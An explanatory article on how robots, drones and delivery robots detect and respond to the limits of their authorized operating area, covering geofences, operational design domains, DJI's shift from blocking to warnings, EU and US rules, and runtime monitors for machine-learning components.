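# How robots and drones should behave at the edge of their authorized operating area

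## What is an authorized operating area, and where is its edge?

An authorized operating area is the set of places and conditions in which a robot, drone or driverless vehicle has permission to work. Several parties may set its limits. An aviation regulator can restrict where a drone flies, a manufacturer can rule out rain or darkness, and a hospital can close some of its rooms to robots. A map rarely shows all of these limits. For example, if a permit covers only daytime flights over a factory, a drone still hovering there after sunset is outside its authorized operating area, even though it hasn't moved.

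Two machines serve as examples from here on. Both are fictional, though machines much like them are already at work.

One example is an inspection drone that photographs pipes, tanks and roofs at a single industrial site, often out of the pilot's sight. Its operator has approval to fly it only there. In the United States, flights beyond visual line of sight have depended on case-by-case permission, which the National Business Aviation Association, a trade group, described as "a web of waivers and exemptions" in *Long-Awaited Proposed BVLOS Drone Rule Published* (2025). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, and the Transportation Security Administration published a proposal for general rules, known as Part 108, on 7 August 2025. Infrastructure inspection is among the uses that the proposal could transform, according to *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026).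 The final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), so the drone in this example flies under an approval written for its site alone.

The other is a hospital delivery robot that carries medicines, samples and linen. It may use the corridors but may not enter patients' rooms. Hospitals have begun to adapt to such robots. The lift manufacturer Schindler retrofitted a Swiss hospital so that robots could more easily move laundry, food, equipment and waste, according to Quirke (2026), in *Schindler retrofits hospital for robots*. In Moscow, six delivery robots have worked in two hospitals since March 2026. By early July they had travelled more than 2,000 kilometres and carried more than two tonnes of goods, according to city figures in the newspaper Российская газета's *В стационарах используют роботов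 на всех этапах оказания медпомощи* (2026). To prepare, the team worked out routes, arranged loading and hand-over points, and trained the staff, the project's head, Sergei Runov, said in the city news agency Агентство «Москва»'s *Роботы-доставщики помогают московским врачам уделять больше времени пациентам*. The ban on entering patients' rooms is part of this example and does not come from these reports.

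### Terms

A geofence is a boundary defined by coordinates that software compares with the machine's position. Stevens and Atkins, in *Generating Airspace Geofence Boundary Layers in Wind*, define it by a polygon on the ground and a minimum and maximum altitude, enclosing a block of air with vertical sides. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Vagal, Markantonakis and Shepherd, 2021) describes a simple polygon check in which software projects a ray from the drone's position and counts the polygon edges that the ray crosses. An odd number means that the drone is inside.

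A keep-in region is an area the machine must not leave, and a keep-out region is an area it must not enter. The inspection drone might have a keep-in region around the whole site and a keep-out region around a chimney within it. The choice between them matters most for places that nobody thought about. If the hospital converts a storeroom into a bedroom and nobody updates the map, a robot with a keep-in list of corridors may not enter the new bedroom, but a robot with only a keep-out list of bedrooms may.

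The term "operational design domain", or ODD, comes from road vehicles. SAE (2021), an engineering standards body, defines it in standard J3016 as the "operating conditions" under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and traffic or roadway characteristics that must be present or absent.

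An ODD records the conditions that designers built a machine to handle. Permission to operate is separate, and often someone else grants it. Suppose the inspection drone can handle winds of up to 12 metres per second, but the site approval allows flights only in winds of up to 8. In a wind of 10, the drone is inside its ODD but outside its authorized operating area. The opposite mismatch is more dangerous, because an approval with no wind limit would permit the drone to fly in a gale it cannot handle.

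The operator is the person or organization responsible for the machine while it works, whether on site or remote. SAE's J3016 uses the verb "operate" for what a human driver or an automated driving system does, but deliberately leaves the noun "operator" undefined. The closest thing to a definition is a list of fleet functions in *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), a technically equivalent text that SAE published with the international standards organization ISO. The functions include checking that vehicles are ready, authorizing each trip, managing emergencies and dealing with the police. Several companies may divide this work, so it matters which of them responds when a robot requests help.

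Fallback is what the machine does when it cannot continue its task within its limits. For road vehicles, SAE and ISO list two triggers, a failure that prevents the system from driving reliably and an exit from the ODD. The goal is a minimal risk condition, which they define as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Pulling onto the hard shoulder is the standard example. There is disagreement about how good the stop has to be. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society objects that if the minimal risk condition is whatever stop a given system can manage, the system always achieves it. Stopping also doesn't suit every machine, since a drone that stops by hovering can stay in the air only until its battery runs down.

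### Lines, conditions and permissions

The edge of an authorized operating area may be a line in space, a limit on conditions or a limit on permission.

A line in space is the easiest of these to store and check, but it stands in for something else, such as a property or a ward, and can fit it badly. Vagal and colleagues point out that a keep-out fence larger than the place it protects shuts drones out of legitimate airspace, while a smaller one lets them into places where entry may be a crime. For a keep-in fence, the effects are reversed. A fence that is too large lets the inspection drone fly over the neighbours, while one that is too small leaves the last row of tanks uninspected.

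Some limits on an operating area are conditions, such as wind, light and crowding. One example in J3016 is a vehicle for use only on a military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour, which combines a geographic boundary with other kinds of limits. A machine reaches a geographic boundary by moving, so it has some control over when it gets there. But a change in conditions, such as rising wind or the start of visiting hours, can put a machine out of bounds even if it stays where it is.

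It can also be unclear how long a condition must last before it puts a system outside its ODD. SAE notes that a passing change, such as a burst of bad weather, does not necessarily count as leaving the ODD. Its example is a system that needs visible lane markings. On a short stretch of road with obscured lines, the system continues by using a digital map, its other sensors and the vehicle ahead. When the lines disappear again and stay hidden for longer, it asks the human to take over. The standard sets no time limit and leaves the driving system to determine when a change requires fallback. Crowding in the hospital poses the same problem. A visitor squeezing past the robot is normal, but somebody has to decide how many people, and for how many minutes, make the corridor too crowded.

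Limits on permission depend on whose room it is, who may admit the robot, and for what purpose, so two machines at the same coordinates can have different permissions. Stevens and Atkins sort airspace into free, usable and unusable, and usable airspace may already contain other drones' allocations. A new drone might get approval to share that airspace if it has "compatible permissions". Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Weighs Drone Restrictions Near Critical Infrastructure* that the FAA has also proposed a process for limiting drone flights near certain fixed sites. If the example's industrial site obtained such protection, the same boundary could be a keep-in line for its own inspection drone and a keep-out line for everyone else's.

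Permission can also limit what a machine does in a place. The geofencing database that Vagal and colleagues describe may hold permitted hours, noise levels and restrictions on video as well as coordinates. A drone could therefore breach its limits by filming, even inside the permitted area and hours.

### Safe but forbidden, permitted but unsafe

The hospital robot might come to an open door with an empty, well-lit room beyond it. The floor is flat, and the robot could drive in, turn round and leave without touching anything, but it is somebody's room and the robot has no permission to enter. The robot does have permission to use the corridor behind it. If a cleaner has just left the floor there wet, or a medical team is kneeling around a patient who has collapsed, it should not drive on, even though its map and permission haven't changed.

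So a detector of physical danger will miss the forbidden room, and a list of permitted places will miss the wet floor. If the rule is fixed, a single mechanism can cover both kinds of limit well enough: the route planner gives the room a very high penalty, as it would a staircase. This works less well when permission can change while the room stays the same. A nurse may be able to let the robot into a bedroom, but permission doesn't make a staircase safe. The software then needs to record who can lift the rule (perhaps a nurse, the patient or a visitor), for how long and for which delivery, and an ordinary obstacle map has no place for that.

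If the inspection drone has a failing motor, the safest place to land may be an empty field next door, outside the approved area, because the approved site is full of workers and hot pipes. For road vehicles, SAE and ISO accept that an automated system may operate temporarily outside its ODD while it performs a fallback. That exception concerns design conditions, so it does not replace the neighbour's consent to a landing in the field.

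### Why a physical breach differs from a permission error

When a program requests a file it has no right to read, the operating system refuses with an error, and the program can try something else. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* how far this carries over to robots. Their system, Thea, lets an AI model direct a robot by calling its abilities one at a time, much as coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) call programs. Coding agents have permission rules, with denials enforced below the model, and a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach. Wang and colleagues argue that no sandbox contains a physical action and that many actions cannot be undone, so the check has to come before the robot acts.

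Thea enforces a hard limit on clearance from obstacles but leaves privacy to the model's judgement. Before the robot's base moves, a fixed routine takes new measurements of the distance to nearby obstacles and blocks or shortens the movement if there is too little room. The model cannot skip or override this routine. It also has a tool for asking the user's permission before the robot touches something personal, but it decides when to use that tool.

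Momentum is the most obvious reason a drone can't wait until it reaches the boundary to stop. Stevens and Atkins use the formula *V*²/2*a* for the distance a hover-capable drone needs to stop in still air, where *V* is its speed and *a* is its maximum deceleration. At 15 metres per second, with a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, that distance is 22.5 metres, and doubling the speed quadruples it. The software must therefore act while the drone is still some way inside the boundary. A drone also keeps moving after its power is cut. NASA (2020) terminated multirotor flights near a stay-in boundary and studied how the aircraft travelled in free fall while the wind pushed them and the propellers spun down.

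Robots and drones also endanger bystanders, such as people under a flight path or in a hospital corridor, who did not agree to the risk and may not know about it. Some of the harm is permanent, as when a drone hits a cyclist, a blood sample that the laboratory cannot replace is spilled, or a patient is seen undressed. Software can also do irreversible things, such as deleting records or sending a message, so the difference is one of degree. But a program that is refused permission can usually wait without harm, while a drone is still in the air and has to go somewhere, and a robot that stops in a corridor may block a bed.

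### Four tasks

In the file example, the operating system holds the rule, detects the request, blocks it and leaves the program in an ordinary state, all in a single refusal. For a physical machine, these are four separate tasks: stating the limit, detecting it, staying inside it, and responding when that fails. *Defining the operating environment*, safety guidance from the University of York, describes similar tasks for automated vehicles. Developers define the operating conditions, then show that the vehicle operates safely within them, detects when they no longer hold, and in that case reaches a safe state or hands control to a human driver. If developers cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough, they may have to return to the first task and narrow the conditions.

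Each of these tasks can fail separately. Vagal and colleagues list inaccurate fences, lost satellite positioning, bad weather and faulty actuators as causes of drones entering restricted airspace. With an inaccurate fence, the boundary itself is stated wrongly. If the inspection drone's operator draws the boundary along a road when the property ends at a ditch ten metres short of it, the drone can stay inside the fence and still trespass on every flight. If the drone loses satellite positioning, it may not notice that it has reached the boundary. In a strong gust or with a weak motor, it may detect the boundary in time but be unable to stay behind it, and must then rely on its fallback.

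The hospital robot moves at walking pace, so it can easily stop at a doorway. The harder problems are specifying who may let it in and detecting whether that person has done so. A surveyor can settle most of the drone's boundary before take-off, but keeping the drone inside it in wind is harder.

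## Who draws the boundary, and should the machine enforce it or only warn?

Someone has to decide whether the inspection drone must stay inside its site and what happens if it leaves, even when a surveyor has plotted the site's edge to within a few centimetres. Regulators, manufacturers, site owners and users all set these boundaries, and the party with the legal authority often doesn't control the software.

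A regulator can make it illegal to cross a line and can punish the operator afterwards. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, stressed in Unmanned Airspace's *EASA and DJI collaborate to improve awareness* that each member state defines its own drone zones. But a published zone stops a drone only if the software on the drone or in the pilot's app has the zone and refuses the pilot's command to enter it.

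A manufacturer can block every machine it sells from entering certain areas, even though it has no legal authority over the airspace. Its map may then differ from the legal restrictions. *Geofencing DJI* (2023), a notice from the Swiss aviation regulator BAZL, warned pilots that the limits in drones made by the Chinese company DJI might not match Swiss restrictions, and that they had to ask the company to unlock an area.

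A site owner can lock a gate, or set a keep-in region in its contract with the company that inspects its tanks. The owner can't change the software in a stranger's drone, so it has to ask a regulator to restrict the area or a manufacturer to block it. Fire crews and police may need a new boundary within minutes, and emergency geofencing for driverless cars is meant to provide one.

Users can also draw boundaries, such as a keep-out region around a crane that will be on the site for a week, and can usually erase them later. A user's boundary can narrow the authorized operating area but not widen it, because the machine may work only where all the permissions it needs overlap.

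### DJI's change from blocking to warning

DJI, the world's largest drone manufacturer, has tried both blocking and warning. The company says it introduced geofencing in 2013, when there were few formal drone rules, as a voluntary feature to stop pilots from straying into restricted airspace around airports, prisons and government buildings (DJI, 2025).

Fortune (2015) described an update DJI announced that November, which added temporary restrictions in real time, such as those over a forest fire. By default, the drone would not take off in a sensitive location or fly into one, but a user with a verified account could temporarily unlock some of these areas. Other zones stayed closed until DJI manually approved a request. Even approval didn't always help, and DroneDeploy, whose flight app runs on DJI's development kit, told customers in *No Fly Zones / Restricted Areas* that it could not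 guarantee flights in no-fly zones. An unlocking procedure had worked for some customers but not others.

DJI used to block its drones from flying over places such as nuclear power plants, airports and wildfires, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*. It began removing these blocks in January 2024 in the United Kingdom and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France, and did the same in the United States on 13 January 2025. DJI's US apps now show official FAA data, and the former no-fly zones are now "Enhanced Warning Zones". Pilots get an alert that they can bypass, according to The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025).

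On 17 November 2025, DJI began extending the change to all its remaining markets. Agricultural drones were to receive it through firmware updates from December, and the service that handled unlock requests was to close in early 2026. According to DroneDJ (2025), the update would change how pilots plan missions and what they are responsible for in flight.

DJI replaced its own map with an official one and, at the same time, began warning pilots at the boundary instead of stopping the drone. It could have made either change without the other, and some of the arguments for the new policy support only one of them.

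### What the arguments support

DJI mainly argues that the operator is responsible for a flight. In a second statement, it wrote that regulators had had more than a decade to require geofencing and had chosen other tools. These include Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast the equivalent of a licence plate, and LAANC, an automated system that approves flights in controlled airspace near US airports. DJI describes the requirements fairly, but the lack of a mandate doesn't show that the blocks were useless, because regulators have less reason to require a safeguard that the dominant manufacturer already supplies for free.

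According to the same statement, the geofencing system has always been a tool for education, not enforcement. That is hard to reconcile with the company's 2015 announcement. A drone that will not take off is enforcing a limit, even if its designers meant to educate the pilot.

The practical complaints are stronger. A pilot could get instant approval through LAANC and then have to wait while someone at DJI reviewed a separate request. DJI says the delay was hardest on public safety agencies doing lifesaving work. DJI's airport zones also followed a template from the International Civil Aviation Organization that did not always match the FAA's airspace, so one airport could have two different boundaries.

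But DJI could have addressed both complaints without giving up blocking. Official data would have fixed the mismatch, and a LAANC approval could, in principle, have released the lock automatically. DJI might reply that it would have to build such a link with every national authority, and that a broken link would ground a rescue helicopter's scouting drone when it was most needed. Those are real drawbacks, but they are a better reason to provide a reliable override than to remove the lock.

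Critics focused on the sensitive sites the blocks had protected, hundreds of which might now have to install counter-drone equipment, according to Hunterbrook Media's *CHINA’S DJI, WORLD’S LARGEST DRONE MANUFACTURER, NO LONGER BLOCKS FLIGHTS OVER AIRPORTS*. The criticism was sharper because, days before DJI announced the US change, one of its drones had hit a Super Scooper, a firefighting aircraft that drops water, during the Los Angeles fires. The FBI and the FAA were still trying to find the drone's operator at the time of the announcement, according to EurAsian Times' *Beijing Removes “Geo-Fencing” From DJI Drones In The U.S*.

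The collision shows how serious a breach can be, but it is weaker evidence about blocking drones than it looks. It happened before the US change, so the change can't have caused it. It also doesn't show that the old blocks were worthless, because a block over a new fire works only if the restriction has reached that particular drone. The search for the operator shows a limit of any policy that relies on tracing people afterwards. Tracing may deter the next pilot, but it doesn't help the aircraft that has already been hit.

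A block is most useful against pilots who don't know about the restriction. EurAsian Times recalls a DJI drone that crashed on the White House lawn by accident, the kind of flight a geofence can prevent. A determined intruder can buy another brand or build a drone without a geofence, so a power station at risk of attack already needed other defences before January 2025. This weakens Hunterbrook Media's point but doesn't refute it, because guards will find it harder to pick out a hostile pilot if more innocent ones fly over the site.

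Some pilots fall between these two. They know about the restriction but think a quick look will do no harm, and they can easily dismiss a warning. The 2015 self-unlocking system required them to use a verified account and deliberately open the zone. It was a useful middle option, but DJI seems to have dropped it along with the hard blocks when it retired the unlock service.

An out-of-date map causes problems whether the manufacturer chooses to block flights or only warn the pilot. If the map lacks a new zone, the drone will do neither. If the map still shows a zone that the authorities have abolished, a block stops a lawful flight, whereas a warning only annoys the pilot. However, a pilot who has seen many false warnings may also ignore a correct one.

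DJI reported seeing no evidence of increased risk in Europe after the first changes there, but it gave no counts. Settling the dispute would require comparing breaches per flight under each policy and counting the authorized flights that blocks delayed or prevented. Without those numbers, the arguments seem to favour using both blocks and warnings. Hard blocks make sense in the few places where low-flying aircraft are likely, such as runway approaches and active fires, provided that the authority in charge can lift the block immediately. Warnings are enough where a mistaken entry would do little harm.

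This assumes that a pilot will see the warning and have time to act on it. A hobbyist with a drone in view can turn it round. The inspection drone often flies out of its pilot's sight, and an alert has to reach the pilot over a radio link that may have failed. If the drone flies a stored route, there may be no pilot command to trigger the app's warning. In that case the drone's own software has to keep it inside the boundary.

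### Rules for drones in Europe and the United States

European law takes the warning approach for the drones most people fly. Its rules on drone operations define geo-awareness as a function that "detects a potential breach of airspace limitations and alerts the remote pilots" (European Union, 2025). The alert must come early enough for the pilot to prevent the breach. Member states provide the airspace data.

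EASA's *Geo-Zones*, a guide for pilots, says this function is also called geofencing. The name can be confusing because geofencing in DJI's older drones blocked flight. A draft standard in the *Aerospace series* from CEN, a European standards body, requires drones of classes 1 to 3 to detect a potential breach and raise an alert, but makes preventing the breach optional.

Manufacturers still differ in where the map comes from and how easily a pilot can turn off its warnings. Unmanned Airspace reported that since January 2026, DJI's drones with an EU class label have used only the zones that national authorities publish. The French manufacturer Parrot (2023) managed the zone data itself and updated them automatically. Its drones warned the pilot before and after entering restricted airspace, but the pilot could switch the function off in the settings.

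According to DJI's *New UK Drone Regulations from 01.01.2026*, pilots in the United Kingdom have to download the official zone file, which the air traffic company NATS publishes, and load it into DJI's apps themselves. This gives them the right map, but they have to remember to keep it current. An outdated map, which was the manufacturer's failure under the old system, may now be the pilot's.

An EU action plan would reinforce this approach. It would lower the registration threshold for drones from 250 grams to 100 so that officials can link every drone to an operator, GPS Daily reported. It would also press member states to improve their maps of the no-fly zones around sensitive locations. Registration would make operators easier to trace and the maps would provide better information, but the pilot would still decide whether to turn back.

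The FAA's August 2025 proposal for Part 108 covers flights out of the pilot's sight, like those of the inspection drone. The operator would draw the boundaries of the area where it intended to fly and ask the FAA to approve that area. The EU defines geo-awareness as a function that only has to tell the pilot about zones a public authority has already drawn. European operators who fly drones out of the pilot's sight need more than that, and often use a risk assessment method called SORA to work out how much containment they need.

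A drone would still share its approved area with crewed aircraft. Ryan explains that, under the proposal, some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to the drone. The exceptions would be aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, the airspace around busier airports, and the most densely populated areas. If the industrial site had a heliport, the inspection drone could be inside its approved boundary and still not have the right of way over an arriving helicopter. The FAA reopened comments on these provisions in January 2026, and the US Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

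The White House office that reviews regulations has had the final rule since 10 July 2026, and the FAA must by law issue it by 7 December. The final text may treat boundaries differently from the proposal.

### Robots in homes, on pavements and at work

Many people first draw a boundary for a robot in a vacuum cleaner's app. Owners can often mark no-go zones on a map, perhaps around a pet's bowl or a tangle of cables, and the robot plans its route around them. A hard block works well here because a mistaken one leaves only a patch of floor unswept. But the account holder controls the boundary, and nobody else checks it. A lodger who wants the robot kept out of a bedroom has to persuade the account holder.

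Pavement delivery robots work among people who haven't agreed to their presence, so cities have used permits to control them. In 2017, for example, San Francisco adopted rules that allowed companies to test such robots only with a permit, in limited parts of the city and with a human operator close by. Refusing or withdrawing a permit is a strong sanction against a company, but it works after the fact and affects the whole fleet. If the city needs to keep a robot off a closed pavement at short notice, it depends on the company to update the robot's map.

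The 2014 edition of the international standard ISO 13482 addresses the hazards of personal care robots, which work close to people and include mobile servant robots that fetch and carry. It treats limits on where a robot can operate as a safety-related function of its control system, alongside stopping and speed control. A boundary drawn in an app has a much lower status, since a software update could delete it without anybody calling that a safety failure. The standard is about injury, however, so it gives a designer good reason to keep a robot away from the top of a staircase but much less help with keeping it out of a bedroom that is private and safe to enter.

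The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), has the most direct legal wording on this question. Under its rules, if a machine has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and can operate with varying levels of autonomy, its control system "shall not cause" it to "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". A warning would not satisfy this requirement, because the manufacturer has to design the control system so that the machine stays within its limits.

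The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive of 2006. It largely excludes drones, because it does not cover means of transport by air. It also excludes household appliances covered by the EU's rules on electrical or radio equipment, probably including most robot vacuum cleaners. The hospital delivery robot would probably fall under the regulation as autonomous mobile machinery, meaning a mobile machine that can carry out its essential safety functions in its working area without constant human involvement.

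Such a machine must either work in an enclosed zone with protection around the edge, or carry sensors that detect nearby people, domestic animals and other obstacles. The risk assessment may call for both. Nobody can fence off a hospital corridor, so a robot working there would need the sensors. Where a supervisory function is relevant, a remote supervisor must be able to receive alerts from the machine, and the machine must not operate while that function is inactive. The supervisor may use the function only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. On a plain reading, a supervisor therefore cannot remotely authorize the machine to enter a forbidden room.

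In July 2026, the European Union amended its rules for robots that use AI in their safety functions, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. It took machinery out of the part of its AI Act that applies high-risk requirements directly, and told the European Commission to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that this leaves workers' safeguards unsettled for two years. They imagine a forklift that doesn't brake because its AI fails to recognize the driver's colleague, and that keeps no record that would let the driver find out why.

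Their worry applies less to the movement-space rule. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by a French body concerned with occupational risks, confirms the January 2027 date and notes that the regulation's existing safety requirements still apply in full until then. From that date, control systems with self-evolving behaviour must also make it possible to record the safety-related decisions their software makes, and the data must be kept for a year. But the records serve only to prove compliance to a national authority that gives reasons for requesting them, so the forklift driver in the example would have no right under this provision to see them.

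The meaning of "defined task and movement space" is more uncertain, since the regulation does not define the phrase or specify who sets the limits. A robot's manufacturer must determine the machine's limits during the risk assessment, including its intended use and foreseeable misuse. A hospital using the robot might draw its own map months later. If the manufacturer's instructions tell the hospital to mark forbidden rooms during installation, the marked map is a good candidate for the defined space. If the manufacturer specifies only "for indoor use", the hospital's map may be only a preference.

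It is also unclear whether the regulation covers a boundary that protects only privacy. Its safety requirements apply only where the corresponding hazard exists, and it defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health. The requirements plainly cover a robot that enters a patient's room and knocks over a drip stand, but they may not cover one that enters while the patient is undressing and leaves without touching anything. A robot that runs fixed software on a fixed map might also fall outside the movement-space rule if its behaviour isn't "self-evolving". A hospital that wants to keep the robot out of patients' rooms would do well to put the ban in the purchase contract and have the manufacturer enforce it in the control system.

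## How does a machine tell that it has left its approved conditions?

A machine can check a condition only if someone has defined it in measurable terms. A pilot understands "not in bad weather", but software needs a quantity, a limit and a reading to compare with that limit. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), provides a format for writing an ODD this way. It applies to driverless cars, but drone researchers have also used it.

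### Writing the conditions down

The format has three top-level groups of conditions. Scenery elements are fixed features such as roads, junctions and zones. Environmental conditions include weather, light and the data connection. Dynamic elements are things that move, including the vehicle itself. Each group divides into narrower attributes. For example, weather includes rainfall, which can have a limit in millimetres per hour.

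A short ODD for the hospital robot might look like this, with illustrative numbers:

| Group | Attribute | Limit | How the robot can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Corridor width | At least 1.5 metres | Map and laser scanner |
| Scenery | Floor | Dry, slope up to 3 degrees | Tilt sensor for slope, camera for wetness |
| Environment | Light | At least 50 lux | Light sensor |
| Environment | Network | No gap longer than 5 seconds | Timer |
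| Dynamic | Crowding | No more than 4 people within 3 metres for over 30 seconds | Software that detects people |
| Dynamic | Own speed | Up to 1 metre per second | Wheel sensors |

The ban on patients' rooms is missing because the robot could drive there safely. The ban limits where the robot is permitted to go, and the hospital would add it as an excluded zone.

Under the standard, a developer who permits a broad attribute also permits everything that falls under it, so an ODD that allows "rainfall" without a limit includes cloudbursts. If a system can handle only light rain, the developer has to state a limit in the ODD, and ISO gives the example of 2.5 millimetres per hour. Limits can also depend on each other, as when a vehicle may drive at 70 kilometres per hour on a dry day but only 40 in rain. They can include a duration, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain. Developers can therefore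 record how long a condition must last before it counts as an exit, which SAE left open, though someone still has to decide on the duration.

A fault can tighten a limit while the machine is working. *Adaptive Operational Design Domain* (Mut, Sauter and colleagues, 2024) describes a vehicle with weakened brakes that lowers its top speed to keep its stopping distance the same. Stopping distance is *V*²/(2*a*), where *V* is speed and *a* is deceleration, so a hospital robot that lost half its braking force would have to slow from 1 metre per second to about 0.7.

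### Measurement and judgement

Speed, tilt and light come almost directly from a sensor, but mistakes can still occur when the written limits are turned into software. Torens, Gupta and colleagues, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, wrote an ODD for a drone whose camera looks for people on a landing pad. The drone had to fly between 20 and 50 metres above the ground, because people look too small from higher and too large from lower. Its flight log recorded altitude in millimetres above sea level, so the team had to convert the units and allow for the height of the ground. The final rules raise an alarm below 200 metres and above 230. This fixed correction works only over level ground. For live monitoring, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*,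 subtracted the ground height using a terrain map.

A machine can detect "heavy rain" only if the term has been defined. The Malaysian rainfall service iHydro Sarawak (2026) classifies rain as light up to 10 millimetres in an hour and as heavy from 31. Steady rain of 8 millimetres per hour is light by that scale, but more than three times the limit in ISO's example. The measuring period also matters. If those 8 millimetres all fall in ten minutes, the hourly total still counts as light, although the rate during the shower is 48 millimetres per hour.

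"Crowded" has no standard unit. The sample ODD defines it as a count of people, but the robot gets that count from a vision model that may miss a child behind a trolley. The robot would then be using its vision model to decide whether conditions are suitable for that same model. A ceiling camera or the hospital's visiting hours would provide a separate check.

Torens and colleagues describe the same difficulty with cloudiness and urban surroundings, which no single sensor measures, and suggest using external data for the weather. They conclude that if the necessary sensor is missing or has failed, the machine cannot establish whether it is inside its ODD and cannot safely use the AI component. A monitor should therefore treat a machine whose status is unknown as outside its ODD.

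### A runtime monitor, step by step

Suppose the inspection drone is approved to fly in winds of up to 8 metres per second, averaged over ten seconds. The approval has to state the averaging period, because a one-second gust can exceed the limit while the ten-second average stays below it.

The monitor first estimates the wind, either from a wind sensor or from how far the drone has to lean to hold its position. Averaging the readings smooths out noise but introduces a delay. If the wind is rising by 3 metres per second every minute, a ten-second average trails the current wind by 0.25 metres per second, and a one-minute average by 1.5.

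The monitor also needs a margin for error. If the estimate can be wrong by 0.75 metres per second in either direction, and the delay adds 0.25, that margin is 1 metre per second. The monitor therefore declares an exit when the estimate reaches 7, not 8.

With a single threshold, however, the drone might keep switching back and forth. Suppose estimates taken every half minute are 6.6, 7.1, 6.8, 7.2, 6.7, 6.3 and 5.9. If 7 is the only threshold, the drone leaves its approved conditions twice and re-enters them twice in three minutes. If it has to wait until the estimate falls to 6 before resuming, it leaves once, at the second reading, and returns at the last. Engineers call this use of separate exit and entry thresholds hysteresis.

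These margins reduce flying time. In steady wind, an estimate of 7 could mean a true wind of only 6.25, well within the approval. After the exit, the drone also stays out of action at 6.7, even though it was allowed to fly in that wind a few minutes earlier. A more accurate sensor would recover some of that time without adding risk.

Drones already on sale have wind monitors. The *High Wind Failsafe Trigger* page of drone manufacturer DeltaQuad's manual describes a monitor that starts a preset action, such as returning home or landing, when the drone detects wind above 14 metres per second.

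A monitor can also warn before the machine leaves its approved conditions. The altitude rules for the landing-pad drone include warnings at 25 and 45 metres, 5 metres inside each limit. ISO says that monitoring should forecast an exit early enough for the system to respond.

An early warning matters because a change in conditions can make a machine's current behaviour unsafe at once. *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs*, an article from the German research institute Fraunhofer, gives the example of a car following another at a distance that is safe on a dry road. When it starts to rain, the gap may already be too short. In driving simulations, Salvi, Weiß and Trapp found that switching abruptly to the settings for new conditions could itself create critical situations, and proposed changing the settings gradually.

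### Inside the ODD, but outside the model's abilities

Flight tests suggest that checking the ODD makes an AI component more reliable. Torens and colleagues flew a drone twelve times, eleven of them over mannequins, and sometimes deliberately broke the limits by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. In a sample of 587 images from all the flights, 74% of the model's detections were correct, and it found 51% of the mannequins. In the images taken inside the ODD, 96% of its detections were correct, and it found 87% of the mannequins. Many of the test flights broke the limits by a wide margin, so the improvement would probably be smaller for a drone that had only drifted up to 52 metres.

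An ODD describes conditions with a handful of attributes, while a vision model learns from a limited set of images. "Clear daylight, with one fully visible runway" covers thousands of runways, most of which the model has never seen. It may fail on an unfamiliar one, and it can also fail on an image much like those it learned from. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, therefore distinguish three types of monitor:

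- An ODD monitor checks the operating conditions, usually by applying fixed rules to data from other sensors.
- An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor examines the model's internal values or its output for signs that this particular answer is wrong.

The hospital robot could need all three. Its ODD monitor would stop it in a dark corridor, and its out-of-distribution monitor might react to a smeared lens. If the corridor is bright and the lens is clean, but the model doesn't recognize a patient lying on the floor, only an out-of-model-scope monitor has much chance of detecting the failure. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes this kind of failure, in which an image can look normal and the model can give a confident answer even though the internal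 features it normally relies on are absent.

Dario and colleagues tested the three types of monitor on a model that finds the runway in images of a landing. They trained the model on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle, but not the weather, for which there was no data. The out-of-distribution monitor measured brightness, saturation, visual complexity and the amount of edges. The out-of-model-scope monitor compared values from the model's last layer before the output with those recorded during correct detections.

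The results, as percentages of all test images, were:

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the model's errors, but mostly because they rejected 41% of the images. Rejecting the same share at random would have caught only slightly fewer errors. The model was still wrong on about 18% of the accepted images, compared with 20% without monitoring. The out-of-model-scope monitor was the most selective, catching a fifth of the errors while rejecting about a tenth of the images.

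Dario and colleagues argue that the monitors complement each other, because their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. This is weak evidence, since three monitors that rejected images at random would also catch largely different errors. The team kept the monitors simple to illustrate the categories and concluded that they reject too many correct answers for safety-critical use.

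In a second test, the team added blur, fog, noise and other damage to the images. With medium blur, the model was wrong on 42% of the images, and the out-of-distribution monitor caught every error. It also rejected every correct answer, which effectively switched the model off. That may be the right response when a camera has lost focus. The out-of-model-scope monitor did badly in this test, catching only about 6% of the errors under the heaviest noise.

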